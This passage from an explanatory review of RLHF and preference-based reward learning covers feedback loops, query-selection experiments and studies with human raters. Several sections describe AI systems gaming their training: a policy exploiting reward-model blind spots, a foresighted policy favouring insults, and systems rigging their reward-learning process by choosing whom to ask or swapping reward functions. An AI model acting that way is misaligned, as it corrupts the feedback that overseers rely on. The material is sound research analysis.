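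A newer paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), removes the limit on how strongly the data may respond to the model. It studies no-regret learners, meaning those whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If such a learner keeps updating, a random mixture of all the models it has used becomes stable, however the models affect the data. The result covers log loss, which is normally used to fit reward models, but no regret is hard to guarantee for a large neural network.

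The mixture may also take a very long time to become stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the earlier method has to deploy many models. For example, if total regret grows as the square root of the number of deployments, getting average regret down to 0.01 takes about 10,000 deployments, whereas a developer might refit a reward model only a handful of times. Stability is also a modest goal, because a reward model could be perfectly stable while wrongly steering the policy away from all the best responses. Raters would never see those responses, so their feedback wouldn't correct the error.

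### A policy that anticipates the refit

Standard RLHF trains the policy as though the reward model were fixed. *PARL* (2023) objected that this ignores how the comparison data depend on the policy, and so fits the reward to the wrong objective. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what the usual procedure leaves out. They treat the policy as the leader in a game and the reward model as the follower, which refits itself to whatever the policy produces. A policy that took the refit into account would maximise

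learned reward of a response + steering term.

The steering term measures how producing a little more of that response would change the reward model, and how much this would raise or lower the policy's average score.

An example shows why the missing term might matter. Suppose a reward model has one feature, whether a response is detailed (+1) or curt (−1), and the reward is this feature multiplied by a weight φ. For simplicity, raters give each response a numerical score, and φ is chosen to minimise the squared error. The policy gives only detailed responses. Half are sound, with a true value of 3, and half are padded, with a true value of 1. The best fit is φ = 2, so both kinds get a reward of 2.

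Standard training does not favor the sound responses. If the policy drifts towards padding, raters' scores fall and the next refit lowers φ, but this lowers the learned reward for sound responses just as much. For a policy that accounts for the refit, the steering term is the true value minus the learned reward, which is +1 for sound responses and −1 for padded ones. Adding it to the learned reward gives the true values, 3 and 1.

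Gauthier and colleagues conclude that a foresighted policy tends to correct itself, while standard RLHF can suffer what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and refitting on the resulting data reinforces the errors. They propose adding an approximation of the steering term to the training objective as a penalty. In their tests with small networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, as in the example. Their theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have.

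Accounting for the refit does not always help, however. If we add a curt insult with a true value of −10 to the example, the reward model gives it −2. If the policy insults people occasionally, raters mark the insults down so heavily that the refit raises φ, and all the detailed responses then score higher. The steering term for the insult is +8, so its total is 6, more than for a sound response. If 1% of responses were insults, φ would rise from 2 to 2.08 and the policy's average score from 2 to about 2.04, while the average true value would fall from 2 to 1.88. The same formula that favoured sound responses now favours insults, because the policy still maximises its score from the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues claim only that accounting for the refit can help in settings where standard RLHF collapses.

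*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of standard training. It shows that, under certain local conditions, training the policy to score well also leads it towards responses that the reward model misjudges. Those responses are informative training examples, so exploiting the reward model helps to expose its errors. This can repair the reward only if the reward model can learn to correct those errors. With the detailed and curt responses, raters could mark down any number of padded ones without teaching the reward model to recognise padding.

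### Rigging the learning process

In the examples so far, the raters' opinions stayed the same. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that can affect what people tell it about its goal. It learns its reward function and acts on it in the same run, and tries to maximise whichever function it ends up with.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Banking is easier and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. The child can ask either parent, and the outcome depends on what the child knows about their opinions.

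- If the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable. The right career is a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50%. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
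- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks the career by picking the parent.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if nothing the system does can change the average reward function it expects to learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same average as some uninfluenceable one.

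Riggable learning can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an unriggable process never leads to this, and that every riggable process would if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

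An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a program is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It is normally rewarded for winning, but before the toss it can swap the reward functions for the two colors, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The program should still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

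Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small grid, where each step subtracted 0.1 points. When both parents would say "doctor", the program learned not to ask. Without an answer, it treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it went straight to the banker's money and calculated its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1. When the parents' opinions were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It calculated an average reward of 5.2, but the true figure was 2.45 if the mother's opinion is taken as correct.

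Their remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said without the system's interference. They compare three instructions about a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the system must maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, it cannot influence the goal. If it must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, it can still write its own note but gains nothing by doing so. In the grid, the corresponding rule defined the right career as the one the mother would name if the program went straight to her. Under this rule, when both parents favoured medicine, the program went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents' opinions were independent, it walked the extra distance to the mother and averaged 5.0.

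This remedy is hard to build because somebody has to define what counts as asking a parent, and the system has to estimate an answer that nobody gave. It also conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Leike, who worked on both papers, had argued in 2018 for continuing feedback because it lets people correct the reward. A system can't manipulate a goal that nobody can influence, but its designers have to get the learning process right in advance.

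These results do not directly describe standard RLHF, in which a chatbot is scored by the current reward model and is not rewarded for changing the next one. The chatbot can still learn, without any foresight, to mislead raters who mistake confidence for accuracy. But this exploits a mistake that raters already make, whereas rigging means changing the answers a system receives so that its goal becomes easier.

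Rigging doesn't require sophisticated planning, though. The programs in the grid learned by simple trial and error, with only 36 possible states. They learned to avoid a parent because the same run included both the question and the reward that depended on the answer. The results would therefore be more relevant to a system trained on long interactions in which it asks people what they want and is then rewarded based on their replies.

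### When preferences move

People's preferences can also change even when no system gains from the change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on the chosen ones, and the users' tastes shift towards the new model's typical outputs.

Suppose a model writes in either a formal or a casual style, and users choose between two outputs at a time. Their tastes adapt completely each round, so the reward for a style equals its share of the latest model's output. If 60% of the output is formal, the gap in reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the formal text wins 55% of the mixed pairs. The next model's formal share is

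0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.55 ≈ 0.624.

After ten rounds it is 96%. If casual writing had started at 60%, it would have taken over instead. If users' tastes were fixed, the style they preferred would eventually win from any starting share, but here the early majority wins because users come to like what they see. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They prove that any output with distinctive features can become the only one if its starting share is large enough and users' tastes are already close enough to it.

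Mixing in a fixed set of reference data can prevent this. Near an even split, one round in the example multiplies the distance from 50% by 1.25. If a proportion s of the training data is chosen outputs and the rest is an evenly balanced reference set, the multiplier becomes 1.25s, so the styles return to an even split if reference data make up more than 20% of the total.

Wei and colleagues prove in general that enough reference data lead to a single outcome from every starting point, but their bounds are very loose. For users as selective as those in the example, their upper bound on the multiplier is about 139, even with tastes held fixed. An argument based on this bound alone would require more than 99% reference data. The theorem is good evidence that reference data can stabilise such a loop, but it does not give a useful estimate of how much a developer would need.

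Training on the outputs that users choose can backfire when models interact, even if preferences are fixed. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train partly on each other's outputs. A single model gets closer to what its users want as it trains on more of the outputs they choose. With two models, the same training can move a model further from what its users want, because selecting for one model's users changes the data that the other model learns from, and the other model's outputs then return to the first. Zhang and colleagues also find that the system stabilizes if each model trains on enough real data.

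None of the models in this work plans ahead, so it is closer to current practice than the theory of rigging is. But its models train directly on chosen outputs, without a separate reward model. It also assumes how quickly tastes change. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants can shift users' opinions, but this doesn't establish how quickly raters' preferences would follow a chatbot. In RLHF, the closest equivalent of reference data would probably be a fixed set of old comparisons included in every refit. These would tie the reward to judgements people made before they saw the newer models, including any they have since had good reason to change.

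## Controlled experiments on choosing queries

Picking queries at random takes no extra computing and keeps the answers representative of the pool of candidates. A more sophisticated selection rule is worth using only if it does better with the same number of answers. Researchers can test this without paying human raters by simulating them. They train the same system twice, changing only the selection rule, and score both policies on the true reward. In such experiments, sophisticated rules have sometimes done better than random selection and sometimes worse. The source of the candidate queries has made a more consistent difference than the way the program picks among them.

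### Uncertainty, disagreement and information

The rule discussed earlier, which selects the pair with a predicted preference nearest to 50:50, needs only one reward model. But a prediction of 50% can arise in two ways. There may be good evidence that the clips are of equal quality, in which case the rater's answer will be random and uninformative. Or there may be too little evidence to predict which clip is better, in which case the answer is useful. Distinguishing these cases requires several reward models that all fit the answers collected so far.

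Suppose two reward models fit Hopper's data equally well. For each pair of clips below, each model predicts the chance that the rater will prefer the clip named first.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally clean backflips | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A backflip and a forward flip | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
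| A high flip and a fast flip | 70% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| A clean flip and a wobbly flip | 99% | 61% | 0.72 | 0.036 | 0.20 |

Uncertainty about the answer is the entropy of the average prediction p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Disagreement is the variance of the models' predictions. Information gain is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

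For the backflip and the forward flip, this is 1.00 − 0.29 = 0.71. The two models predict opposite answers with near certainty, so the rater's choice will nearly rule out one of them. For the two clean backflips, it is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, because both models give each answer a 50% probability and neither answer would count against either model. A rule based on uncertainty alone cannot distinguish these two pairs.

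Disagreement and information gain usually rank pairs similarly, but not always. The variance is slightly higher for the high and fast flips, while the information gain is higher for the clean and wobbly ones, because a preference for the wobbly flip would nearly rule out the model that gave it a 1% chance.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use a coarser measure of disagreement. If a fraction p of the models rate one clip higher, the score is p(1 − p). With three models, the score can only be 0 if they all agree or 2/9 if they split. The clean and wobbly flips would score 0, since both models rate the clean one higher.

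### The 2017 ablations

Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement rule with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. On the simulated robots, each version got 700 simulated answers, and the researchers averaged five runs. On Atari video games, each version got 5,500 answers, and they averaged three runs. Picking queries at random worked better than disagreement on some tasks. But the researchers published learning curves without totals, and with three to five runs, a small difference between two curves could easily be chance.

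Stopping the queries early in training did more damage. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the policy went on to do things that no rater had judged. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips presumably contained plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad and little that winning one is good.

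Clip length also mattered on the robots, where single frames worked much worse than clips of one to two seconds. Longer clips were more useful per query but less useful per frame. Raters needed time just to understand what a very short clip showed, so the researchers chose the shortest clip length at which the time per answer grew in proportion to length.

For Atari, they also kept only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight as the policy changed. This and the Pong result suggest that an answer's value depends on when the program asks for it, which ranking queries by disagreement does not take into account.

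### Selection from a fixed dataset

Shin and colleagues studied reward learning from old recordings, without collecting new behaviour. The program selects pairs of clips from the recordings, learns a reward from the answers, and then trains a policy on the same recordings. Before comparing selection rules, they checked whether the standard tasks could test reward learning. They replaced the true reward everywhere with either zero or its average, and trained as usual. On six of 17 tasks, one of these constant rewards did at least as well as the true one. If the recordings show mostly good behaviour, a policy can do well by imitating them, whatever the reward.

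The experiments used only the five tasks on which an empty reward did clearly worse. The simulated rater always preferred the clip with more true reward. Scores in the table are scaled so that a policy trained on the true reward gets 100 and a policy acting at random gets 0.

| Task | Random queries | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
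| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. According to the paper's discussion, disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but in its results random queries did much better on merging traffic. Information gain has the highest average only because of the kitchen robot task, where even the true reward led to a raw score of 0.3, so a small change in raw score looks large. On the other four tasks, information gain averages 88, random queries 89 and disagreement 96.

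All these figures come from an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. The researchers also tried dropout, which takes less compute and gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it. With dropout, the same two selection rules averaged about 72 and 69 over the five tasks, compared with 87 for random queries. A formula for the value of a query therefore needs a good estimate of uncertainty to work well.

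Disagreement also beat random queries on most of the tasks that had failed the check, but these wins are weak evidence. On one such task, a hopping robot with recordings of expert behaviour, disagreement scored 93 and random queries scored 69, while using the average reward everywhere would have scored 108 on the same scale.

### Queries about what the policy does now

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why elaborate rules so often barely beat random selection, a result they say two earlier studies had found. Methods later than Hopper's store a policy's past behaviour and reuse it for training, which saves a lot of simulation. They also draw queries from this store, much of which shows things the policy no longer does.

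In the simplest test, a program had to move a dot from one corner of a square to the opposite corner. It got eight queries in all, each comparing two five-step clips. Random selection and selection by disagreement both tended to pick clips from parts of the square that the current policy did not visit. Answers about those parts may improve the reward model as a whole, but they don't help the program decide where to move next. When the program took its queries from the latest runs, it learned the route considerably faster.

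Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let ε be the average error in the learned reward over the situations that the current policy encounters, α the average error in the program's estimate of the total rewards that follow from the learned reward, and γ the discount factor. Then the average error in the policy's estimated value is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α.

With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the error in the total. Reward errors in situations that the policy never encounters do not appear in the formula. But the bound covers only how well the program can evaluate its current behaviour, so it does not guarantee that the reward model will correctly score better behaviour that the policy has not tried.

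The main part of the remedy is a smaller pool of runs. For most tasks, the researchers cut it from the last 100 runs to the last 10 and picked pairs from it at random. They also trained the policy on an equal mix of recent and older experience, and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones to get more data from every answer. They compared this package with PEBBLE, a widely used method that selects pairs by disagreement. Both were tested with a simulated rater that never errs, using B-Pref, a benchmark and code framework that Kimin Lee and others released in 2021.

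| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | New method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
| Robot arm, opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

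The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs. The new method had the higher mean in all 15 reported combinations of task and budget, with a median gain of 36%. The standard deviations are large, and for the robot arm the advantage is small relative to them. The new method also includes more than a selection rule, but in separate tests on three of the tasks, changing only the pool improved PEBBLE considerably.

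Random selection from a good pool thus beat a clever rule applied to a poor one. This also fits the 2017 results. Christiano and colleagues took Hopper's clips from its recent behaviour, so they avoided the problem without naming it, except in the version where they stopped asking for new comparisons.

The theory of sampling bias recommends keeping some chance of selecting every item in the pool, but when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store, the policies got worse. However, their raters followed a single reward exactly, and most of the tasks reward steady progress, such as moving faster or standing higher, so feedback on behaviour close to the policy's own is likely to be enough. A policy that had settled on a mediocre behaviour and needed to discover a very different one might benefit more from queries about other behaviours. Local feedback also has to continue,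 and in some of the harder tasks the policies stopped improving once it ended.

### Differences that matter for behaviour

Information gain has a related weakness, because it values every fact about the reward equally. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose to value only the facts that affect what the designer cares about. (An acquisition function is the formula that scores candidate queries.)

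Suppose that a robot arm is learning to feed a patient and that two things are unknown. One is whether the patient wants the spoon to come from the left or the right. The other is whether the patient minds a humming noise that only the training robot makes. Each possibility is equally likely. The patient would answer a query about direction correctly 90% of the time and one about the noise 99% of the time. The information gains are

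direction: 1 − H(0.90) = 0.53 bits,
noise: 1 − H(0.99) = 0.92 bits.

Maximising information gain therefore means asking about the noise, although the robot that will feed the patient is silent.

The alternative starts with a function f(R, R′) that measures how well two rewards agree for the purpose at hand. The program selects the query that maximises

the average, over possible answers and over pairs of rewards drawn from the beliefs it would then hold, of f(R, R′).

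For the feeding robot, let f be 0 if two rewards imply the same direction and −1 if they do not. At the start, two rewards drawn at random from the program's probability distribution disagree half of the time, so the average of f is −0.5. A query about the noise leaves the average at −0.5. After a query about direction, the program assigns 90% probability to one direction, so two draws disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This raises the average to −0.18, so the program chooses the query about direction.

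Nobody knows the true reward, so the program cannot measure how well a candidate reward agrees with it. Ellis and colleagues instead compare the candidates with one another, assuming that the true reward is roughly one of them. Their method includes ordinary information gain as a special case. An earlier rule by Wilde and others, with a similar aim, shows the rater the best behaviour under each of two plausible rewards, but it requires an efficient way to find the best behaviour for any reward.

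Ellis and colleagues tested their method on rewards that have to transfer to a new setting. In an artificial task, the distribution of the 15 features changed after training. In a feeding task, the program learned a reward from clips of one model of robot arm, and the researchers tested it on another. In a language task, the program compared Reddit comments about pets' health and then had to judge comments about philosophy, using features such as sentiment and reading difficulty. The simulated raters' answers matched the true reward about 95% of the time.

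The new method beat information gain in all three settings, by up to 85%. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare it with random selection, so its advantage could partly reflect how poorly information gain handles a change of setting. They also scored the learned rewards with the same measures of agreement that guided the queries. The method has to maintain a probability distribution over all the parameters, which is practical with 15 weights, and the researchers leave the extension to large neural networks to future work.

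### Two opposite results with language models

Rules for choosing queries when training chatbots have mainly been tested with online DPO, which applies DPO repeatedly to new responses from the current model. A judge, usually another model, chooses between the responses.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, report that a good rule clearly beats random selection. Their rule uses the gradient, the direction in which training on a pair would push the model's weights. If g is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards, the pair's score is

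√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where V adds up g gᵀ over the pairs already selected. The score is low if earlier pairs have already pushed in that direction many times. In the earlier example of a reward with weights for clarity and humour, after 400 comparisons along clarity and 4 along humour, another clarity query scores 1/√400 = 0.05 and another humour query 1/√4 = 0.5. The rule would select humour until the coverage evened out. For a real language model the full matrix would be far too large, so the researchers compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

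*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds little or no benefit from active selection. The paper's selection rule first picks the prompts where the model's own responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the model's implicit reward.

| | Lin and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Qwen2.5-7B |
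| Tasks | Summarising Reddit posts, long answers to questions | Harmlessness, helpfulness, general instructions |
| Candidate pool | 3,000 pairs per round, from 1,000 prompts with three new responses each | Pairs of new responses from the current model |
| Labels | 50 per round | About 10,000 per run, as the training settings imply |
| Judges | One reward model per dataset | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
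| Measure of success | Mostly the average score from the same reward model | Win rate against the starting model, and accuracy on seven standard benchmarks |

The paper's results are, if anything, more negative than its title. The paper tests 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs each. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of them, including all six in which a version of GPT-5 was the judge. In one of those six, Qwen3-1.7B trained for harmlessness won 85% of comparisons with its starting model after random selection and 66% after active selection. When GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, the win rates were 55% and 49%, so active selection did not improve on the starting model.

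But the rule that lost is an odd one, because it picks pairs with a large gap in the model's implicit reward. If that reward is roughly right, the winner of such a pair is predictable. A gap of 3 means a predicted share of about 95%, so the answer will usually confirm what the model already predicts. This is nearly the opposite of asking about the pair closest to 50:50. The two papers agree on this kind of rule, the only kind both tested. Lin and colleagues found that an earlier rule of the same kind did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that large gaps are informative early on, when the model is often wrong about them, and become useless as it improves.

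The labelling budgets also differ greatly. When only 50 pairs are chosen out of 3,000, the choice can matter a lot, whereas thousands of labels will cover most of what matters anyway. Oh and colleagues propose a further reason, that the current model's own responses are already relevant to what it needs to learn. This fits the shrunken pool result, since a random pair in online DPO is always about current behaviour. But Lin and colleagues also use fresh responses, so a good pool can't explain the whole difference.

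The positive result also warrants caution because the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the outcome, on 100 prompts per task. The supporting theorem assumes raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and a very wide, simple network, and nobody has fully proved it for the architecture that language models use. Lin and colleagues also expect selection rules to perform more alike on larger models and noisier data, conditions closer to those of real chatbots. Oh and colleagues tested one active rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters and leave open what happens with much larger models.

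A side experiment in *ActiveDPO* supports choosing data to suit a particular model. The researchers trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples, then gave both the same three sets of comparisons. The set that helped one copy most helped the other least.

In practice, the choice between active and random selection may depend on the costs of computing and labeling. In the negative study, one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time, nearly three minutes, is hard to justify when a judge model can label more pairs almost for free, but it may be worthwhile when people have to read two long answers for every label.

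Oh and colleagues suggest one possible use for their rule: active selection may steady the training of fragile models. During harmlessness training with random selection, Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed, losing an average of 10 to 12 percentage points of benchmark accuracy with two of the judges. With active selection it lost almost nothing. But when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with one of the same judges, it lost an average of 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random selection. Each setting had three runs, so a single collapse can produce either pattern.

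### Simulated raters and real mistakes

Simulated raters are useful for measuring how many labels a method needs, because researchers can count every label and repeat a run with a new random seed. But most simulated raters answer from one fixed reward, so their preferences can't contradict one another as the preferences did in the example with three chatbot answers. Experiments with such raters therefore can't reveal the bias that lopsided selection caused in that example.

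Simulations with perfect raters also overstate the benefit of selecting pairs of clips with similar rewards. If two clips differ by 0.1 in reward, the simulated rater in the 2017 experiments always picks the better one, while a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks it 52% of the time. Selection rules that favor such pairs would do worse with people than in the simulation.

A rough calculation suggests that rater errors could outweigh the benefit of choosing queries well. With a perfect rater, ten well-chosen queries can identify one reward among 1,024, because each answer halves the candidates. If the rater is right 95% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.71 bits, and the minimum rises to about 14 queries. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would happen if each was right 84% of the time and they erred independently. The minimum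 would then be about 27. Suppose a selection rule halves the number of queries in simulation, but real raters are right on only 70% of the difficult pairs it picks. Each answer would then provide at most 0.12 bits instead of 0.37, about a third as much, so halving the number of queries would not make up for the lost information. Studies with human raters are needed to test whether people do find such pairs harder.

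When a reward model acts as the rater, its faults can make a failing model appear to improve. Oh and colleagues followed one run in which Gemma-2B was trained on the judgements of Beaver-7B, a reward model built for safety. The average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were blank. Meanwhile, the win rate against the starting model had risen from 50% to over 70%. A rule for choosing queries that got more information from each of Beaver-7B's judgements might only have produced the blank responses sooner.

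## Studies with people answering the queries

A simulated rater can compare any two clips, but a person may not be able to tell similar ones apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference between those two clips.

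### Questions that people can answer

A popular rule at the time, called volume removal, tends to choose such queries. It favours the query whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. If p is the average predicted chance that the rater picks the first of two clips, the score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p),

which is highest at 50%. For two options, this is the nearest-to-50:50 rule in another form. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query offering the same clip twice gets the highest possible score, although the answer would reveal nothing. They suggest that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best query usually settled on something else.

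They replaced it with information gain, which gives a pair of nearly identical speeds a low score because the rater would be guessing between them, whatever speed they liked best.

Raters can also have a third option, "about equal". The researchers model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that people notice. The chance of picking clip x over clip y becomes

σ(r(x) − r(y) − δ),

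and whatever probability the two clips leave over goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the value in the simulations, a rater would call two clips with the same reward "about equal" 46% of the time, and two clips 2 points apart 22% of the time. The simulated raters gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option. The researchers also derive a rule for when to stop: give each query a cost, and stop once no query is worth more than it costs.

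Fifteen people answered queries about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered queries about a real robot arm. For each task, they got 15 queries from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule each came from. Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also less likely to say that they could not tell the clips apart when answering these queries, and they preferred the behaviour from the reward learned with information gain.

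So a rule that accounts for the rater can produce both easier queries and a better result. But the user study did not include randomly chosen queries, and in the simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection. Much of information gain's advantage may come from the faults of volume removal. The rule also doesn't measure difficulty directly, and treats a comparison as hard only when the two rewards are close.

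### Close, or merely hard to see

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can also be hard because an important difference is difficult to notice. One chatbot answer may be much worse than another because of a subtle error that a hurried reader misses. If p is the chance that a rater picks the better option, Xing's model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + β × (true gap in reward).

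Here β measures how much of the gap the rater notices with limited attention, and η is any bias towards one option regardless of its merit, such as one caused by its position on the screen. The Bradley–Terry model is the case where β is 1 and η is 0. With η at 0, a gap of 0.2 with β = 1 and a gap of 2 with β = 0.1 both give a 55% chance of choosing the better option, so however many answers that query gets, they can't show whether the gap is small or the rater missed most of a large one. Finding out which option is better also takes about 100 times as many answers when β falls to a tenth of its value.

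Uneven attention can change the ranking. Suppose all raters agree that the true rewards of three answers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C have the same layout, so C's mistake stands out beside B, and β is 1. A has a different layout, so comparing it with the others takes careful reading, and β is 0.2 against B and 0.1 against C. Then A beats each of the others 55% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if all pairs are equally common, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 59%, so the usual fit ranks B first. Unlike the earlier example with three chatbot answers, this one doesn't require raters to disagree with one another about what they want.

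Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes contained more cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, than chance would explain. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could differences in taste among voters. A second dataset, of perceptual comparisons, gives more direct evidence. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the true difference as others', and response times helped to show how large the difference was, beyond what the choices showed. Recording response times might therefore help to separate close comparisons from hidden differences.

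Hidden differences are a problem for choosing queries by information gain. Once a reward model has wrongly learned that a hidden difference is small, the rule predicts nearly random answers to further queries about it and avoids them. It could therefore avoid the comparisons where a more careful look would be most informative.

### Telling raters what to look at

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried directing people's attention. Their robot arm starts with demonstrations, which can be misleading about features the demonstrator neglected. For example, someone showing the arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug upright but pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. An earlier method by the same group detects which features a demonstrator neglected.

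The new method uses this diagnosis to correct the robot's starting beliefs, or prior. It keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about the features that got proper attention. For the neglected features, it discards the evidence and treats all values as equally plausible. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. The queries with the highest information gain then tend to be about the neglected features, where most of the uncertainty now lies. The robot can also add an explanation, for example saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asking the person to focus on that.

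In simulation, the corrected prior beat the usual one by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The paper's headline figure of "up to 30.8%" is the largest gap, seen after four queries in a scene with a stove. Explanations had mixed effects. When the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the result got worse with more queries. A rater who considers only the laptop gives no information about how to weigh the laptop against everything else.

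Twelve people took part in the user study. Each answered 20 queries in each of four conditions: with the corrected prior, with explanations, with both, and with neither. The researchers told them the four objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop, and away from the person. The corrected prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Separately, they helped by about the same amount, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate gains.

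With explanations, participants also found the queries easier, and their workload score on a standard questionnaire fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. But they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no clear favourite. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

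The improvements in the learned reward were surprisingly consistent for such a small study, perhaps because all participants had the same objectives and started from the same simulated demonstrations. The researchers also gave the system the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, the system sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discarded good evidence.

Xing argues that better queries cannot make up for inattentive raters. Merker and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the best condition combined suitable queries with directed attention. They are not a strong test, though, because anyone who looks can see how close a mug is to a laptop. Asking a rater to focus on the accuracy of a long technical answer doesn't supply the knowledge needed to find the error. Directing attention also has a drawback if the designer's list of features is incomplete,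 because people concentrating on the laptop may not react to a danger that nobody listed.

### What people judge when they compare clips

The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but even a rater who pays full attention may judge by something else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this regret. When chance plays no part, it is

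shortfall = value at the start − (reward collected + value at the end),

where the value of a position is the most reward that anyone could still earn from there.

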